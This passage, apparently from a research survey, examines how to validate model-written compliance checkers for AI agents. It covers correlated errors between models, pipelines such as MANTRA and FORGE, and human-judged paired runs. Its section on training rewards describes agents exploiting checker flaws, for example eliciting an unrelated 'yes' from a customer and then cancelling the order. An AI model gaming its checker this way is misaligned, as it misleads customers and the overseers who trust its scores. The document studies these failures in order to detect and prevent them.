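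Someone still has to decide which rules to check with code, and models are unreliable at this. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, asked four models whether a fixed procedure could settle each of 832 conditions. A procedure can check "within three business days" by comparing two dates, but deciding whether a conflict of interest is "material" takes judgment. The models nearly always agreed on clear cases. But among 24 conditions from an AI agent's rules that needed judgment, they assigned between 29% and 71% to code. A newer model assigned 92%. Rhodes suggests that field names such as `customer_consent_logged` make these rules look more mechanical than they are. A model also produced the reference labels for these rules, so the exact rates are uncertain.

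Rhodes's remedy, COVER, first requires all the models to agree that code can settle a condition. It then generates the check and accepts it only if the check passes three tests:

- It reads only fields that the agent can't write.
- Its verdict responds when those fields change.
- Its verdict stays the same when software rewords the record.

If the shop's cancellation tool had a `customer_confirmed` argument that the agent filled in, a check that relied on it would fail the first test, since the agent could enter "yes" without asking anyone. COVER therefore leaves more conditions to judges. Rhodes considers wrongly giving a rule to a judge the less serious mistake, because it adds a model call, while wrongly giving a rule to code can miss violations on every run. With a judge like the one in *PROBE*, it would also produce a great many false alarms.

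## What goes wrong when models write the tests by which models are judged?

A checker written by a model can contain the same misreading as the agent it grades. Suppose the shop's agent looks up order W1, sees that it is pending, and cancels it immediately because the customer's first message asked for that. The rule requires explicit confirmation, and the opening request doesn't count, so the run breaks the rule. A translator that treats the request as confirmation will write a checker that passes the run, and the results will show the agent and checker agreeing, with no sign of the error.

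How much this matters depends on how often models make the same mistakes. There is good evidence on this from question answering and programming, but almost none from operating policies.

### Four ways to go round in a circle

| Where the circle is | Example in the shop | What the shop sees |
|---|---|---|
| Translator and agent | Both treat the opening request as a confirmation | Unconfirmed cancellations pass |
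| Translator and validator | The model that tests the checker also treats the opening request as a confirmation | The checker passes its tests |
| Checker and training | The checker accepts any "yes", so training rewards an agent for getting a "yes" to some other question | The score rises and the violations continue |
| Translator and choice of rules | The translator sets the confirmation rule aside as too vague to program | The score covers only lookups and statuses |

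If people correctly labeled well-chosen runs, their labels would expose a misreading that the translator shares with the agent or the validator. An agent trained on the checker's score can learn the checker's mistake even if it didn't share that mistake at the start. Rules can also be dropped without any misreading.

### What a shared misreading does to the score

Suppose the agent misreads a rule in a share *a* of cases and breaks it each time, and the checker misreads it in a share *c* of cases. Suppose also that a checker that misreads the rule fails an agent that followed it correctly, and that when both misread it, they do so in the same way. The violations that pass are then the cases in which both are wrong:

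> *h* = *ac* + *ρ* √( *a*(1 − *a*) *c*(1 − *c*) )

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the agent's errors and the checker's. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always fall on the same cases. The checker reports a failure whenever exactly one of the two is wrong:

> reported failure rate = *a* + *c* − 2*h*

With *a* = *c* = 10%, the agent's true violation rate is 10% in every row of this table:

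| Correlation | Violations that pass | Violations caught | False alarms | Reported failure rate | Agent and checker agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9% | 9% | 18% | 82% |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 6.75% | 6.75% | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 9% | 91% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 96.4% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the reported rate of 9% is close to the true rate only because the false alarms nearly offset the missed violations. The checker misses more than half of the violations, and half of its alarms are false.

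The agent and the checker agree in a fraction 1 − *a* − *c* + 2*h* of cases, where *a* and *c* are their error rates and *h* is the share of cases where both are wrong, so the violation stays hidden. If the error rates stay fixed, agreement rises by two percentage points for every extra point of hidden violations. A company without human labels can't tell whether agreement rose because the agent and the checker improved or because their mistakes now coincide more often.

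The example's assumption that two misreadings always match is pessimistic. If the agent takes the opening request as confirmation and the checker wrongly demands two confirmations, the run still fails the check. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) measures separately how often two models are both wrong and how often they then give the same wrong answer. If only a share *s* of the joint misreadings match, the hidden violations fall to *sh* and the reported rate becomes *a* + *c* − (1 + *s*)*h*. With a correlation of 0.5 and *s* = 0.6, 3.3% of cases are hidden violations and the reported rate is 11.2%.

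### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

A company might try to lower the correlation by using one developer's model as the translator and another developer's as the agent, but the evidence suggests that this helps less than one would hope.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Sharing a developer was associated with only two points more agreement on the first leaderboard, while a model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with other models' errors about 5.5 points more often. The models date from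 2025 or earlier, and some questions may have had wrong answer keys, which would make correct models appear to share an error.

The 60% corresponds to *s* in the worked example, not to *ρ*. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports pairwise correlations between 0.74 and 0.82 for the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Using the average of 0.77 in the worked example would hide 7.9% of cases and lower the reported failure rate to 4.1%. A correlation of 0.77 is probably too high for policies, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But surprises may not explain all of the correlation, since the paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

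Weaker evidence suggests that models' confidence doesn't help to identify the errors they share. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's models were confident in the wrong answers they had in common, but the result was based on only 12 such questions and was not statistically significant.

Programming from a written specification resembles translating a written policy into a program. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used coding agents to repeat a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers independently wrote the same missile-defence program. The agents used 23 models and five agent tools, including Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. The 48 programs that passed 200 initial tests then ran on a million random inputs.

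Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Among pairs in which each program failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different tools (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool (65%). Most of the shared failures came from one geometric mistake, drawing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. A few came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles.

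Groups of three programs that decided by majority still did better on average, failing on 131 inputs compared with 387 for single programs. But the worst groups failed on 419, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on 224 problems. Majority votes among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, where a policy checker also most needs a second opinion. The stronger models had more distinctive failures, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar ones, so it is unclear whether the problem will shrink as models improve.

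Model judges also tend to make the same errors as one another. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on training with faulty checkers, cites a finding that nine frontier judges together are worth only about two independent votes.

No study cited here measures the correlation between models' errors on operating policies. It probably varies a lot between rules. Two models are unlikely to misread "only pending orders" in the same way, but they could easily agree on a wrong meaning for "explicit confirmation". In Newcomb and Ochoa's experiment with software requirements, six models' errors were concentrated in the same few sentences.

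### Ten translations that passed their own validation

The most detailed test of the circle between translator and validator comes from Palumbo and colleagues, who built a translation pipeline for their Datalog guard, FORGE, and tried it on the τ²-bench airline policy. The pipeline makes four checks:

1. A model splits the policy into numbered requirements, each with a single condition. Every Datalog rule must name the requirement it implements, and every requirement must have at least one rule.
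2. A model then translates each rule back into prose. It sees the rule and the requirement's number but not the original wording, so it can't read the intended meaning into an ambiguous rule. It then compares its description with the requirement.
3. The pipeline works out from recorded runs how the data is structured, such as which label marks the customer's messages. This exposes rules that never fire because they look for the wrong label.
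4. The agent works through some tasks without a guard. At each point where the guard would have made a decision, a judge reads the policy and the conversation and gives its own verdict. The pipeline revises the rules until they agree with the judge, except where the judge's label proves to be wrong.

The judge uses the same model as the translator, so the last check can't catch a misreading that both share. MANTRA reports finding no shared hallucination in its own pipeline.

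Palumbo and colleagues ran the current pipeline five times and an earlier version five times. All ten translations ended up agreeing with the judge on every recorded decision. Each then served as a guard on three airline tasks that the pipeline hadn't used, with five attempts per task. Success rates ranged from 53% to 100%, and only three of the ten translations matched the hand-written rules' 100%. The five translations from the current pipeline scored 100%, 100%, 93%, 87% and 67%.

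Seven of the eight failed attempts under the current pipeline were on one task, in which the guard refused a cancellation that the policy allows. The main defect concerned the customer's reason for cancelling. The policy offers several routes to a cancellation, and the reason matters only on the route through travel insurance. In simplified form, the rule should be:

> G( cancel → within_24_hours ∨ airline_cancelled ∨ ( insured ∧ covered_reason ) )

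The translations made a covered reason necessary on every route:

> G( cancel → covered_reason ∧ ( within_24_hours ∨ airline_cancelled ∨ insured ) )

The first formula lets a customer who booked this morning cancel for any reason, while the second requires a covered reason. The guard also failed to recognise the customer's wording of the reason in this task. The hand-written rules failed to recognise it too, but this did no harm because they gave the customer another way to qualify for cancellation. In some of the failed attempts, the guard instead refused because it required the customer's latest message to confirm the cancellation.

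The recorded runs couldn't reveal this defect. They contained three attempted cancellations, and the judge marked all three as violations, one because the agent hadn't checked eligibility and two because the customer hadn't confirmed. A rule that banned every cancellation would also have matched the judge's verdict on all three. Finding the defect required at least one cancellation that the policy permits without a covered reason.

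This is strong evidence that agreement on recorded runs can hide a bad translation. It is weaker evidence of a shared misreading. The judge's reasons for the three labels don't depend on the disputed clause, so it may have interpreted that clause correctly. A judge from another developer, or a person, would have given the same three labels.

Back-translation should have been more likely to catch the error, since the faulty rule differs visibly from the policy. It may have failed because the model had already lost the link to insurance when it split the policy into requirements. The back-translated rule would then have matched a requirement that was also wrong.

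The test on new tasks measured whether the agent finished its work, so it could expose rules that were too strict but would often miss rules that were too lax. A translation that scored 100% may still allow things the policy forbids.

### Evidence from tests for code

Researchers have studied the same problem more thoroughly in programming, where models write both the code and its tests. This is only an analogy, because a software test compares a program's output with an expected answer, while a policy checker judges a sequence of actions. But in both cases a model has to work out from prose what should happen.

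The order in which a model writes code and tests greatly affects how many faults the tests detect. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs by five models and asked the models for tests. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when a model wrote them after the faulty code in the same conversation, and 25% when the model saw only the task description in a new conversation. Asking the model to reason step by step first did not remove the difference.

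The tests written from the description alone covered about as much of the code as the other tests, so thoroughness doesn't explain the result. They often reached the faulty behaviour in fewer cases, but their expected answers were more likely to be right. Models that had seen the code tended to treat its behaviour as correct. Even the tests written from the description alone missed 75% of the faults, though the researchers had chosen faults that were hard to find.

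In ToolGuard, a model describes the test cases from the policy before any code exists. This is the better order, but one misreading of the policy can still affect both the tests and the code.

Model-written tests also tend to catch the kinds of mistakes that models make. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, found that errors in model-written programs cluster tightly, while human errors vary much more. Test suites built from model output missed a far larger share of human bugs than of model bugs, but they missed some model bugs too. When the researchers took model-written solutions that had passed one benchmark's tests and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, it rejected 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.

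Writing more tests of the same kind has limited value because they overlap. Ma and colleagues estimate that the chance of detecting a fault levels off at about

> 1 − (1 − *p*)^(1/*r*)

where *p* is the chance that one test detects the fault and *r* is the average correlation between tests. If *p* is 20% and *r* is 0.3, even an unlimited number of tests will detect only about 52% of such faults. With *r* = 0.1, the limit is 89%.

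Models also pass tests they wrote themselves more easily than official tests. *Coding Triangle* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) found that when a model supplied both the inputs and the expected outputs, its pass rate was up to 40% higher than on the official tests. When the model supplied only the inputs and a correct program calculated the outputs, the difference was at most 5%, so most of the bias came from the expected outputs. If this carries over to policies, a model can safely help invent situations for testing a checker, as long as a person decides which ones break the rule.

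### When the score becomes a reward

Elkoussy and Perez already use their AgentLTL compliance score as a training reward, and a company could use any generated checker the same way. The checker's mistakes would then affect what the agent does as well as how it scores.

Random grading mistakes do surprisingly little damage in training. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a model trained with reversed rewards on 40% of the questions reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found something similar for code. The best test score during training was 0.87 with a 30% chance of each kind of error, compared with 0.89 with a 5% chance.

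A mistranslated rule gives the same wrong verdict every time the same situation arises, so it matters whether the agent can bring about that situation. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". After training, 0.6% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 86% when the checker was correct. When the checker instead wrongly accepted answers that opened with "Certainly", 64% were correct. The model didn't exploit an error that occurred only half the time.

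In the shop, a checker that accepts any "yes" as a confirmation is dangerous because an agent can easily get one. It could ask "Shall I look up your order?" and then cancel the order when the customer agrees. A checker that mishandles the status "pending (items modified)" is less dangerous in training because the agent can't easily choose which orders customers ask about. It can, however, create that status by modifying an order first. Errors that depend on inputs outside the model's control usually had a slower or more limited effect in the studies Gupta and Joshi reviewed.

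Natural mistakes may also do less harm than planted ones. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model twice on the same 250 tasks, once with the original tests (about three per task) and once with about a hundred newer tests per task. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points, but the two versions of the model differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs, but the model already wrote the same kinds of faulty program before training, and training did not make them more common.

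In this experiment, the weak tests mainly misled anyone reading the training score. But the model had only 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps. A stronger agent with more training would have more chances to find gaps in its checker.

### Rules that never enter the score

A rule without a checker can't lower the score, however often the agent breaks it. τ²-bench's airline and retail policies both limit the agent to one tool call at a time, but neither the benchmark's reward nor the hand-written FORGE policies include this rule. Palumbo and colleagues found that 34.5% of the airline agents' tool-using turns contained more than one call, compared with 34.0% when the guard was active.

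This omission shows how large an unmeasured problem can be. Limits on what models can formalise did not cause it, because people wrote those policies and a program can count tool calls.

When models choose which rules to check, they are most likely to leave out those that need judgement. Hong and colleagues considered only 34 of the 57 requirements for a medical-records assistant enforceable by ordinary code. If an agent broke those 34 rules in 2% of its runs and the other 23 in 15%, the checker would report 2%. Agents may well do worse on the rules that are hard to program, since vague wording makes a rule harder both to translate into code and to follow. No study here has measured this, so a 98% pass rate on the 34 rules is little evidence of how well an agent follows the other 23.

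### Reasons to worry less

The best reply to the worry about circularity is that translation happens once, and people who don't share the model's habits can inspect the result. Someone who knows the airline's cancellation rules could have spotted the FORGE defect in a single line. The reply fails if the inspector is another language model, or if the system writes a new translation for every conversation. Reviewers may also do better if they decide what a rule requires before they read the code. Konstantinou and colleagues found that models accept the behaviour of code they have already seen, and people may make the same mistake.

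Another reply is that every agent faces the same checker, so comparisons between agents remain fair even if the absolute scores are wrong. That isn't true if one agent shares more of the checker's misreadings. Suppose the checker misreads the rule in 10% of cases:

| Agent | True violation rate | Correlation with the checker's errors | Reported failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model as the translator | 10% | 0.5 | 9% |
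| Unrelated model | 5% | 0 | 14% |

The unrelated agent breaks the rule half as often but gets the worse score. Kim and colleagues found a similar distortion when they used one model's answers to grade others. Measured accuracy was too high for models weaker than the grading model, especially those from the same company, and too low for stronger ones. The reply is more convincing when comparing two versions of the same agent, such as before and after a change to its instructions, because both probably share the checker's misreadings to a similar degree. It fails again if the newer version was trained on the checker's score.

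Reading a rule may also be easier than following it. A translator can work on one sentence at a time, while an agent has to apply dozens of rules throughout a long conversation. Many violations are probably lapses, in which the agent fails to apply a rule it would interpret correctly, and there is no particular reason for these to coincide with the checker's misreadings. FORGE's record of refused calls is some evidence for this. It refused 246 calls on airline and retail tasks, and the largest group, 85, lacked a required lookup, login or confirmation. Most of these look like lapses, although the group would also include calls from an agent that misread the opening request as a confirmation.

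Research on judging finished work is less encouraging. In *Coding Triangle*, Zhang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 could recognise many of its own failures on the hardest problems, but also tended to accept its own programs as correct. In a small exploratory test, Zhang found that two frontier models were poor at recognising their own faulty programs that had passed the tests, but much better at spotting a weaker model's errors. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. Checking may therefore become harder as agents improve.

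These results concern whole answers, and a single clear rule is much easier to assess. When a rule is ambiguous, however, the translator reading it has no advantage over the agent following it. Both must interpret the same sentence, and neither can learn by rereading it whether the shop counts an opening request as confirmation.

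## How can a translation be tested without trusting the translator?

No published method completely removes the need to trust the translator. Most methods compare the translation with something else that a model wrote, so they miss any mistake that both contain. If every model involved misreads the policy in the same way, the mistake goes undetected until a person judges a run that exposes it. The methods can, however, reduce that person's work from reading a whole program to answering a few yes-or-no questions.

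The table applies each method to one mistake. The translator of the shop's rule has left out "only pending orders may be cancelled".

| Method | What it compares | Does it find the mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-checking | The checks and a separately written model of the procedure | Only if the model of the procedure has the condition |
| Repeated translation | Several translations of the same text | Only if at least one has the condition |
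| Round trip | The formula and a formula rebuilt from its back-translation | No, because the back-translation lacks the condition too |
| Proof | The code and a formal specification | Only if the specification has the condition |
| Altered rules | The checker and deliberately damaged copies of it | No, because the condition isn't there to damage |
| Paired runs | The checker's verdicts and a person's | Yes, if someone writes a pair for that condition |

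### MANTRA: checks against a model of the procedure

The most complete attempt at cross-checking is *MANTRA*, which researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems published in May 2026. It produces tests for agents from a manual and a list of tools:

1. Software splits the manual into passages and picks a few that belong together.
2. A language model writes up to four situations for these passages. Each has a request for the agent and a set of facts, such as whether an item is in stock.
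3. The model writes checks for each situation, which require calls, forbid calls or put them in order.
4. Separately, the model writes a "world model" of the same passages, which lists what must be true before each tool call and what the call changes.
5. Ordinary code turns both into constraints. The SMT solver Z3 searches for runs of up to 16 steps on which they disagree.
6. The model reads each conflicting run, decides which side is wrong and proposes a repair, for up to five rounds. People can handle whatever remains.

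GPT-5.4 did all the work that needed a language model, including settling the conflicts.

In the hardware example, an employee needs a monitor that is in stock. An early set of checks *C* required calls to `check_inventory` and `assign_warehouse_picker` but accepted them in either order. The world model *W* allowed the assignment only after an inventory check.

The forward search looks for a run that satisfies the checks but makes a call too early:

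> *C* ∧ *W*(other tools) ∧ *W*(effects) ∧ ¬*W*(preconditions)

The effects and preconditions here belong to the tools that the checks mention. The simpler query *C* ∧ ¬*W* would let the solver return useless conflicts, such as a run in which an inventory check takes place but the system doesn't record it. With the full query, Z3 found this run:

> `assign_warehouse_picker`, then `check_inventory`

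The checks accept this sequence of calls because both required calls occur, but the world model rejects it because the assignment comes before any inventory check. GPT-5.4 repaired the checks by adding `precedes(check_inventory, assign_warehouse_picker)`.

*MANTRA* reports that this removed the conflict. But `precedes` still accepts a run with an extra assignment before the inventory check, so the solver should have found that run next, unless another check allows only one assignment.

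The backward search looks for checks that are too strict. It takes each check *cⱼ* in turn and asks whether the world model allows a run that breaks only that one:

> *W* ∧ (all checks except *cⱼ*) ∧ ¬*cⱼ*

Suppose GPT-5.4 had also written a rule that always requires a call to `check_legacy_portal`, which the manual requires only when an item is out of stock and has a long lead time. The solver would return an inventory check followed by an assignment, which violates only the new rule. GPT-5.4 would then have to decide whether to delete that rule.

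This search also flags correct checks, because the world model lists what the agent may do but not what it must achieve. In a published test about a laptop, the world model allows a run in which the agent sets the delivery options but never assigns a picker. The solver therefore flags the requirement to assign one, even though it is correct, and the test depends on GPT-5.4 to keep that requirement.

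This method can't find some overly strict checks. MANTRA's language uses two checks to limit a tool to one call. One forbids calling the tool before another call to it, and the other forbids calling it after. A run with two calls breaks both checks, so it never counts as breaking only one. This may be why the researchers had to remove unjustified limits on mineral tests by hand.

### How much survived, and how good was it?

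| Manual | Tests generated | Passed validation | Kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company operations | 166 | 65 | 63 | 38% |
| *Sneaky Sasquatch* doctor | 162 | 53 | 47 | 29% |
| Cabin safety | 164 | 43 | 43 | 26% |
| τ²-bench retail | 75 | 47 | 44 | 59% |
| τ²-bench airline | 80 | 57 | 57 | 71% |
| τ²-bench telecom | 56 | 32 | 31 | 55% |
| **Total** | **703** | **297** | **285** | **41%** |

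The airline row contains an error, because *MANTRA* also reports that only 49 airline tests passed the forward search, which comes before the backward search.

A yield of 41% is acceptable for a benchmark, which can use whichever tests remain, but a company translating its own policy can't discard the rules on which two versions disagree. The discarded tests may also be the most informative if many of them involve ambiguous passages, but nobody reviewed their conflicts.

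The researchers read all 297 validated tests and found none in which the checks and the world model shared a hallucination. If they would have noticed any such case, finding none in 297 puts the true rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. That is a big assumption, because they were inspecting their own system's output and the paper describes no independent review.

Two of the published tests also raise doubts. In the laptop test, neither the checks nor the world model requires an inventory check before the assignment, although the paper calls this constraint essential in the monitor example. The manual only says to assign a picker if the item is in stock, so both omit a requirement rather than invent one. The omission may make little difference if the agent needs the inventory tool to find the item number.

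The other test concerns a patient who asks for eye drops but has a faint glow. The quoted manual prescribes anti-radiation medication for this, while the printed checks require `bed_rest`, so an agent that follows the manual would fail. The mismatch may be an error in the paper rather than in the test. If the test does require bed rest, its world model must also have accepted bed rest, or the forward search would have reported a conflict.

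Another weakness is how conflicts are settled. The solver can detect that two descriptions disagree, but not which one matches the manual. In the monitor example, GPT-5.4 could have deleted the world model's precondition instead of adding the missing check. That would also have removed the conflict, and the test would have accepted the wrong order.

### Are the agents skipping calls, or are the checks wrong?

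*MANTRA* tested six agent models and collected 10,895 failed checks. In 58% of these, the agent never made a required call with the required arguments. In another 18%, an ordering check failed because its reference call was missing. Only 2% involved the right calls in the wrong order. The paper concludes that agents mostly fail by skipping calls, especially lookups.

Faulty checks could account for part of the 76%. A call with a slightly different argument counts as missing, so any exact strings left in the checks would inflate the figure. An agent that gave the glowing patient the right medicine would also count as having skipped a call.

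An agent can also fail several checks by skipping one call. In a cabin-safety test about an unruly passenger, three of the nine checks involve notifying the captain, and an agent that doesn't do so fails all three.

The retail results are the hardest to explain by agent carelessness alone. Agents missed `get_item_details` more often than any other lookup, with 615 failures. Yet the five models with published figures rarely changed retail data before looking something up. The highest rate was 8.4% of attempts, and three models never did it. This leaves open whether the policy requires this particular lookup. Two published world models of the retail policy disagree on a similar point. One requires a product lookup before an exchange and the other doesn't, so at least one of them misstates the policy.

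Some of the skipping is surely real. Rabinovich et al. and Kang et al. also found agents that changed data without the lookups their policies required. But the 76% is a share of failed checks, and nobody has counted how many of those checks required something the manual doesn't. The retail tests would be a good place to start, because GPT-5.4-mini failed all five attempts on 46% of them.

### Several translations of the same text

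Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a commercial service for verifying chatbots' answers about company policies, relies on repeated translation. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification* (Bayless, Buliani and colleagues, 2025) reported that the service exceeds 99% soundness. A later version of the paper, by An, Bayless and colleagues, shows the trade-off involved.

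The service translates the policy into logical rules. Three models then separately translate each question and answer, and a solver compares the results. The service approves an answer only if all three translations agree and the answer follows from the rules.

| Setting | Correct answers approved | Wrong answers approved | Soundness | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One translation | 317 of 1,131 | 27 of 558 | 98.4% | 28.0% |
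| Two of three must agree | 191 of 1,131 | 14 of 558 | 99.2% | 16.9% |
| All three must agree | 169 of 1,131 | 10 of 558 | 99.4% | 14.9% |

Soundness here is the share of all decisions that were not wrong approvals, so a system that never approved anything would score 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge this and report recall alongside it. A more revealing measure is the share of approvals that were wrong, which fell from 27 of 344 (7.8%) to 10 of 179 (5.6%) when all three translations had to agree. Most of the gain in soundness therefore came from approving about half as many answers.

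This tradeoff can be sensible for a chatbot, because a person can handle the answers it withholds. A policy checker that gave no verdict on most runs would be much less useful.

The service also repeats the translation only for the questions and answers. It translates the policy once, so a misread rule affects all three comparisons equally. To protect a trajectory checker from misread rules, an organisation would have to translate the policy several times.

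It would then have to test the translations for equivalence, because two translations can produce the same solver result and still mean different things. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) gives an example in which replacing ">" with "<" changes a formula's meaning, but the solver still reports it as satisfiable. A solver could find a rule satisfiable whether it applied to hardware over $2,000 or under $2,000.

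The round trip is a variant that starts from a single translation. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026), Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett translate a legal rule into logic, translate the logic back into prose, formalise that prose, and use a solver to compare the two formal versions. They tested this on Texas statutes. If the versions differ, one of the steps went wrong. But if the first step drops a condition, the later steps work from the incomplete rule and the versions match. FORGE's pipeline compares its back-translation with a requirement, so it can similarly miss errors that were already in the requirement.

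### Turning a disagreement into one question

When two translations of a policy differ, a solver can produce a short run on which they give different verdicts. A person who knows the policy can judge that run without reading either formula.

Take the question of whether an unprompted request counts as confirmation in the shop. Let *asks(o)* mean that the customer asks to cancel order *o* without being prompted, and *agrees(o)* that the customer says yes when the agent proposes it. The strict reading *S* accepts only the second:

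> *S*: G ∀*o* ( cancel(*o*) → O pending(*o*) ∧ O agrees(*o*) )

The lenient reading *L* accepts either:

> *L*: G ∀*o* ( cancel(*o*) → O pending(*o*) ∧ ( O agrees(*o*) ∨ O asks(*o*) ) )

The solver makes two searches. The first, for *S* ∧ ¬*L*, finds nothing, because every run that satisfies the strict reading also satisfies the lenient one. The second, for *L* ∧ ¬*S*, needs a cancellation with an earlier "pending" record and an earlier request, but no earlier agreement. With one event per step, the shortest such run has three steps:

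1. A lookup shows W1 as pending.
2. The customer asks to cancel W1.
3. The agent cancels W1.

The shop's manager only has to say whether the agent followed the policy. "Yes" selects *L*, and "no" selects *S*.

The same method works for the rule's other ambiguities:

| What the rule leaves open | Run for the manager to judge |
|---|---|
| Does an unprompted request count as confirmation? | Agent looks up W1 (pending); customer asks to cancel it; agent cancels it |
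| Must the confirmation come after the lookup? | Agent asks whether to cancel W1; customer says yes; agent looks up W1 (pending) and cancels it |
| Does the latest record decide? | Agent looks up W1 (pending) and asks whether to cancel it; customer says yes; agent looks it up again (shipped) and cancels it |

These three choices allow 2³ = 8 readings of one sentence, but three answers are enough to pick one reading. Most managers would surely reject the last run, but the formula with "once pending" accepts it.

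Some systems already produce such runs or cases. Saha and colleagues' NeuroSTAR has a language model judge them, which is faster but brings back the problem of shared misreadings. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) uses the solver's example to reword an ambiguous requirement, then shows the user the result to edit. Amazon's service shows users two differing translations of an answer and a case that fits only one of them.

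The solver can only separate readings that some translator has written down. If every translation treats a request as confirmation, no run distinguishes them. The solver also needs a vocabulary that can express the difference. If both formulas use *confirmed(o)*, they are identical, and the disagreement lies in the component that decides which messages count as confirmed. Someone has to test that component separately with real messages.

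### Proofs that the code matches a specification

In *interwhen*, a model writes a specification of each rule in Lean (a language for computer-checked proofs), a program that checks the rule, and a proof that the program agrees with the specification. Unlike MANTRA's search, the proof isn't limited to runs of 16 steps. It rules out programming mistakes such as a reversed comparison, so a reviewer needs to read only the specification.

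The proof can't detect a mistake in the specification itself. If the specification of the shop's rule requires a confirmation but not a pending order, a program with the same gap will pass. The proof also doesn't cover the step that extracts facts from the run. This matters little for tool calls, where the researchers found no extraction errors in 14,600 calls, but it would matter for the customer's confirmation.

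The agent Qwen3-30B succeeded in 32% of attempts at telecom tasks without checks, 84% with the Lean programs, and 88% with Python programs that people had validated. The agent received all the information at the start, and there was no simulated customer. These results suggest that proofs don't have to make the checks much less useful. They are weak evidence that the Lean programs match the policy, because task success doesn't measure that.

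One of the added rules checks that the agent adds exactly 2 GB of data. The benchmark's tasks expect that amount, but the telecom policy allows any amount up to 2 GB. *interwhen* describes the policy as incomplete on this point. The rule helps the agent succeed on the benchmark, but it would fail an agent that added 1 GB, which the policy allows. Rules taken from the policy alone raised success only to 42%. Most of the remaining gain came from rules based on recorded runs and on the task's instructions.

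### Altered rules and paired runs

A set of test runs is useful only if a wrong checker would fail some of them. To find out, an engineer can damage the checker on purpose and see whether any verdict changes. Programmers call this mutation testing. For the shop's rule, trajectories A to D expose four of these seven changes:

| Change to the checker | Run that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Ignores order numbers | C |
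| Bans every cancellation | A |
| Requires a confirmation in every run | D |
| Accepts a run if any one cancellation was proper | B |
| Drops the "pending" condition | None |
| Drops the confirmation | None |
| Requires "pending" *or* a confirmation instead of both | None |

Two more runs fill the gaps. Each is a copy of A with one change:

- **E:** The lookup shows W1 as shipped, but the agent still asks, gets a yes and cancels.
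- **F:** The agent looks up W1, sees that it is pending and cancels without asking.

A correct checker passes A and fails both E and F. A checker that omits the "pending" condition passes E, one that omits the confirmation passes F, and the checker that uses "or" passes both E and F.

A and E differ only in whether the agent keeps the rule about pending orders, and A and F differ only in whether it keeps the rule about confirmation. Pairs like these also show whether a checker reached its verdict for the right reason. The reversed formula that requires a cancellation after every confirmation correctly fails C, but for the wrong reason. It passes both A and E, even though only one of them keeps the rule about pending orders, which shows that it doesn't check that rule.

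Testing a policy with forty rules takes about forty runs that break a rule, plus the correct runs they were made from. A model can draft the runs, but a person should decide which ones break the policy. If the expected verdicts come from the checker itself, deliberately adding errors to the checker still shows whether the runs are varied enough to detect those errors, but the runs can't show whether the original checker was correct.

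*When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026) shows this problem with clinical-trial rules. One model wrote a formal version of the numerical entry criteria, such as age limits, and another wrote a program that had to match it. When both received the same list of facts that software had extracted from the text, 50 of 52 programs matched on the first attempt, and the tests caught every altered rule. Neither model had read the original text, so these results don't show whether the extraction was right.

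Altered rules can still expose some defects without a reference. In a later experiment by Maji, they revealed that two models had agreed on criteria that no patient could meet.

One weakness of paired cases is that artificial mistakes may differ from natural ones. An and colleagues built many of their wrong answers by removing a condition from a correct answer or negating its claim, and they warn that language models may make other kinds of errors.

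The same researchers tested how much human review helps. On Ryanair's refund policy, it reduced the number of wrong answers approved from 2 to 0 out of 18, and raised the number of correct answers approved from 11 to 20 out of 44. The review took several hours. The reviewers had seen some of the test items, so the improvement is probably somewhat overstated. One recurring fault involved an exception in another section of the policy. The translation had one rule denying refunds to passengers who don't travel on a flight that operated, and another granting refunds to passengers who were denied boarding. A test question about denied boarding exposed the contradiction.

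### Would a different model family help?

Models from two different developers should share fewer misreadings of a policy than two copies of the same model, so comparing their translations should expose more mistakes, though not all of them.

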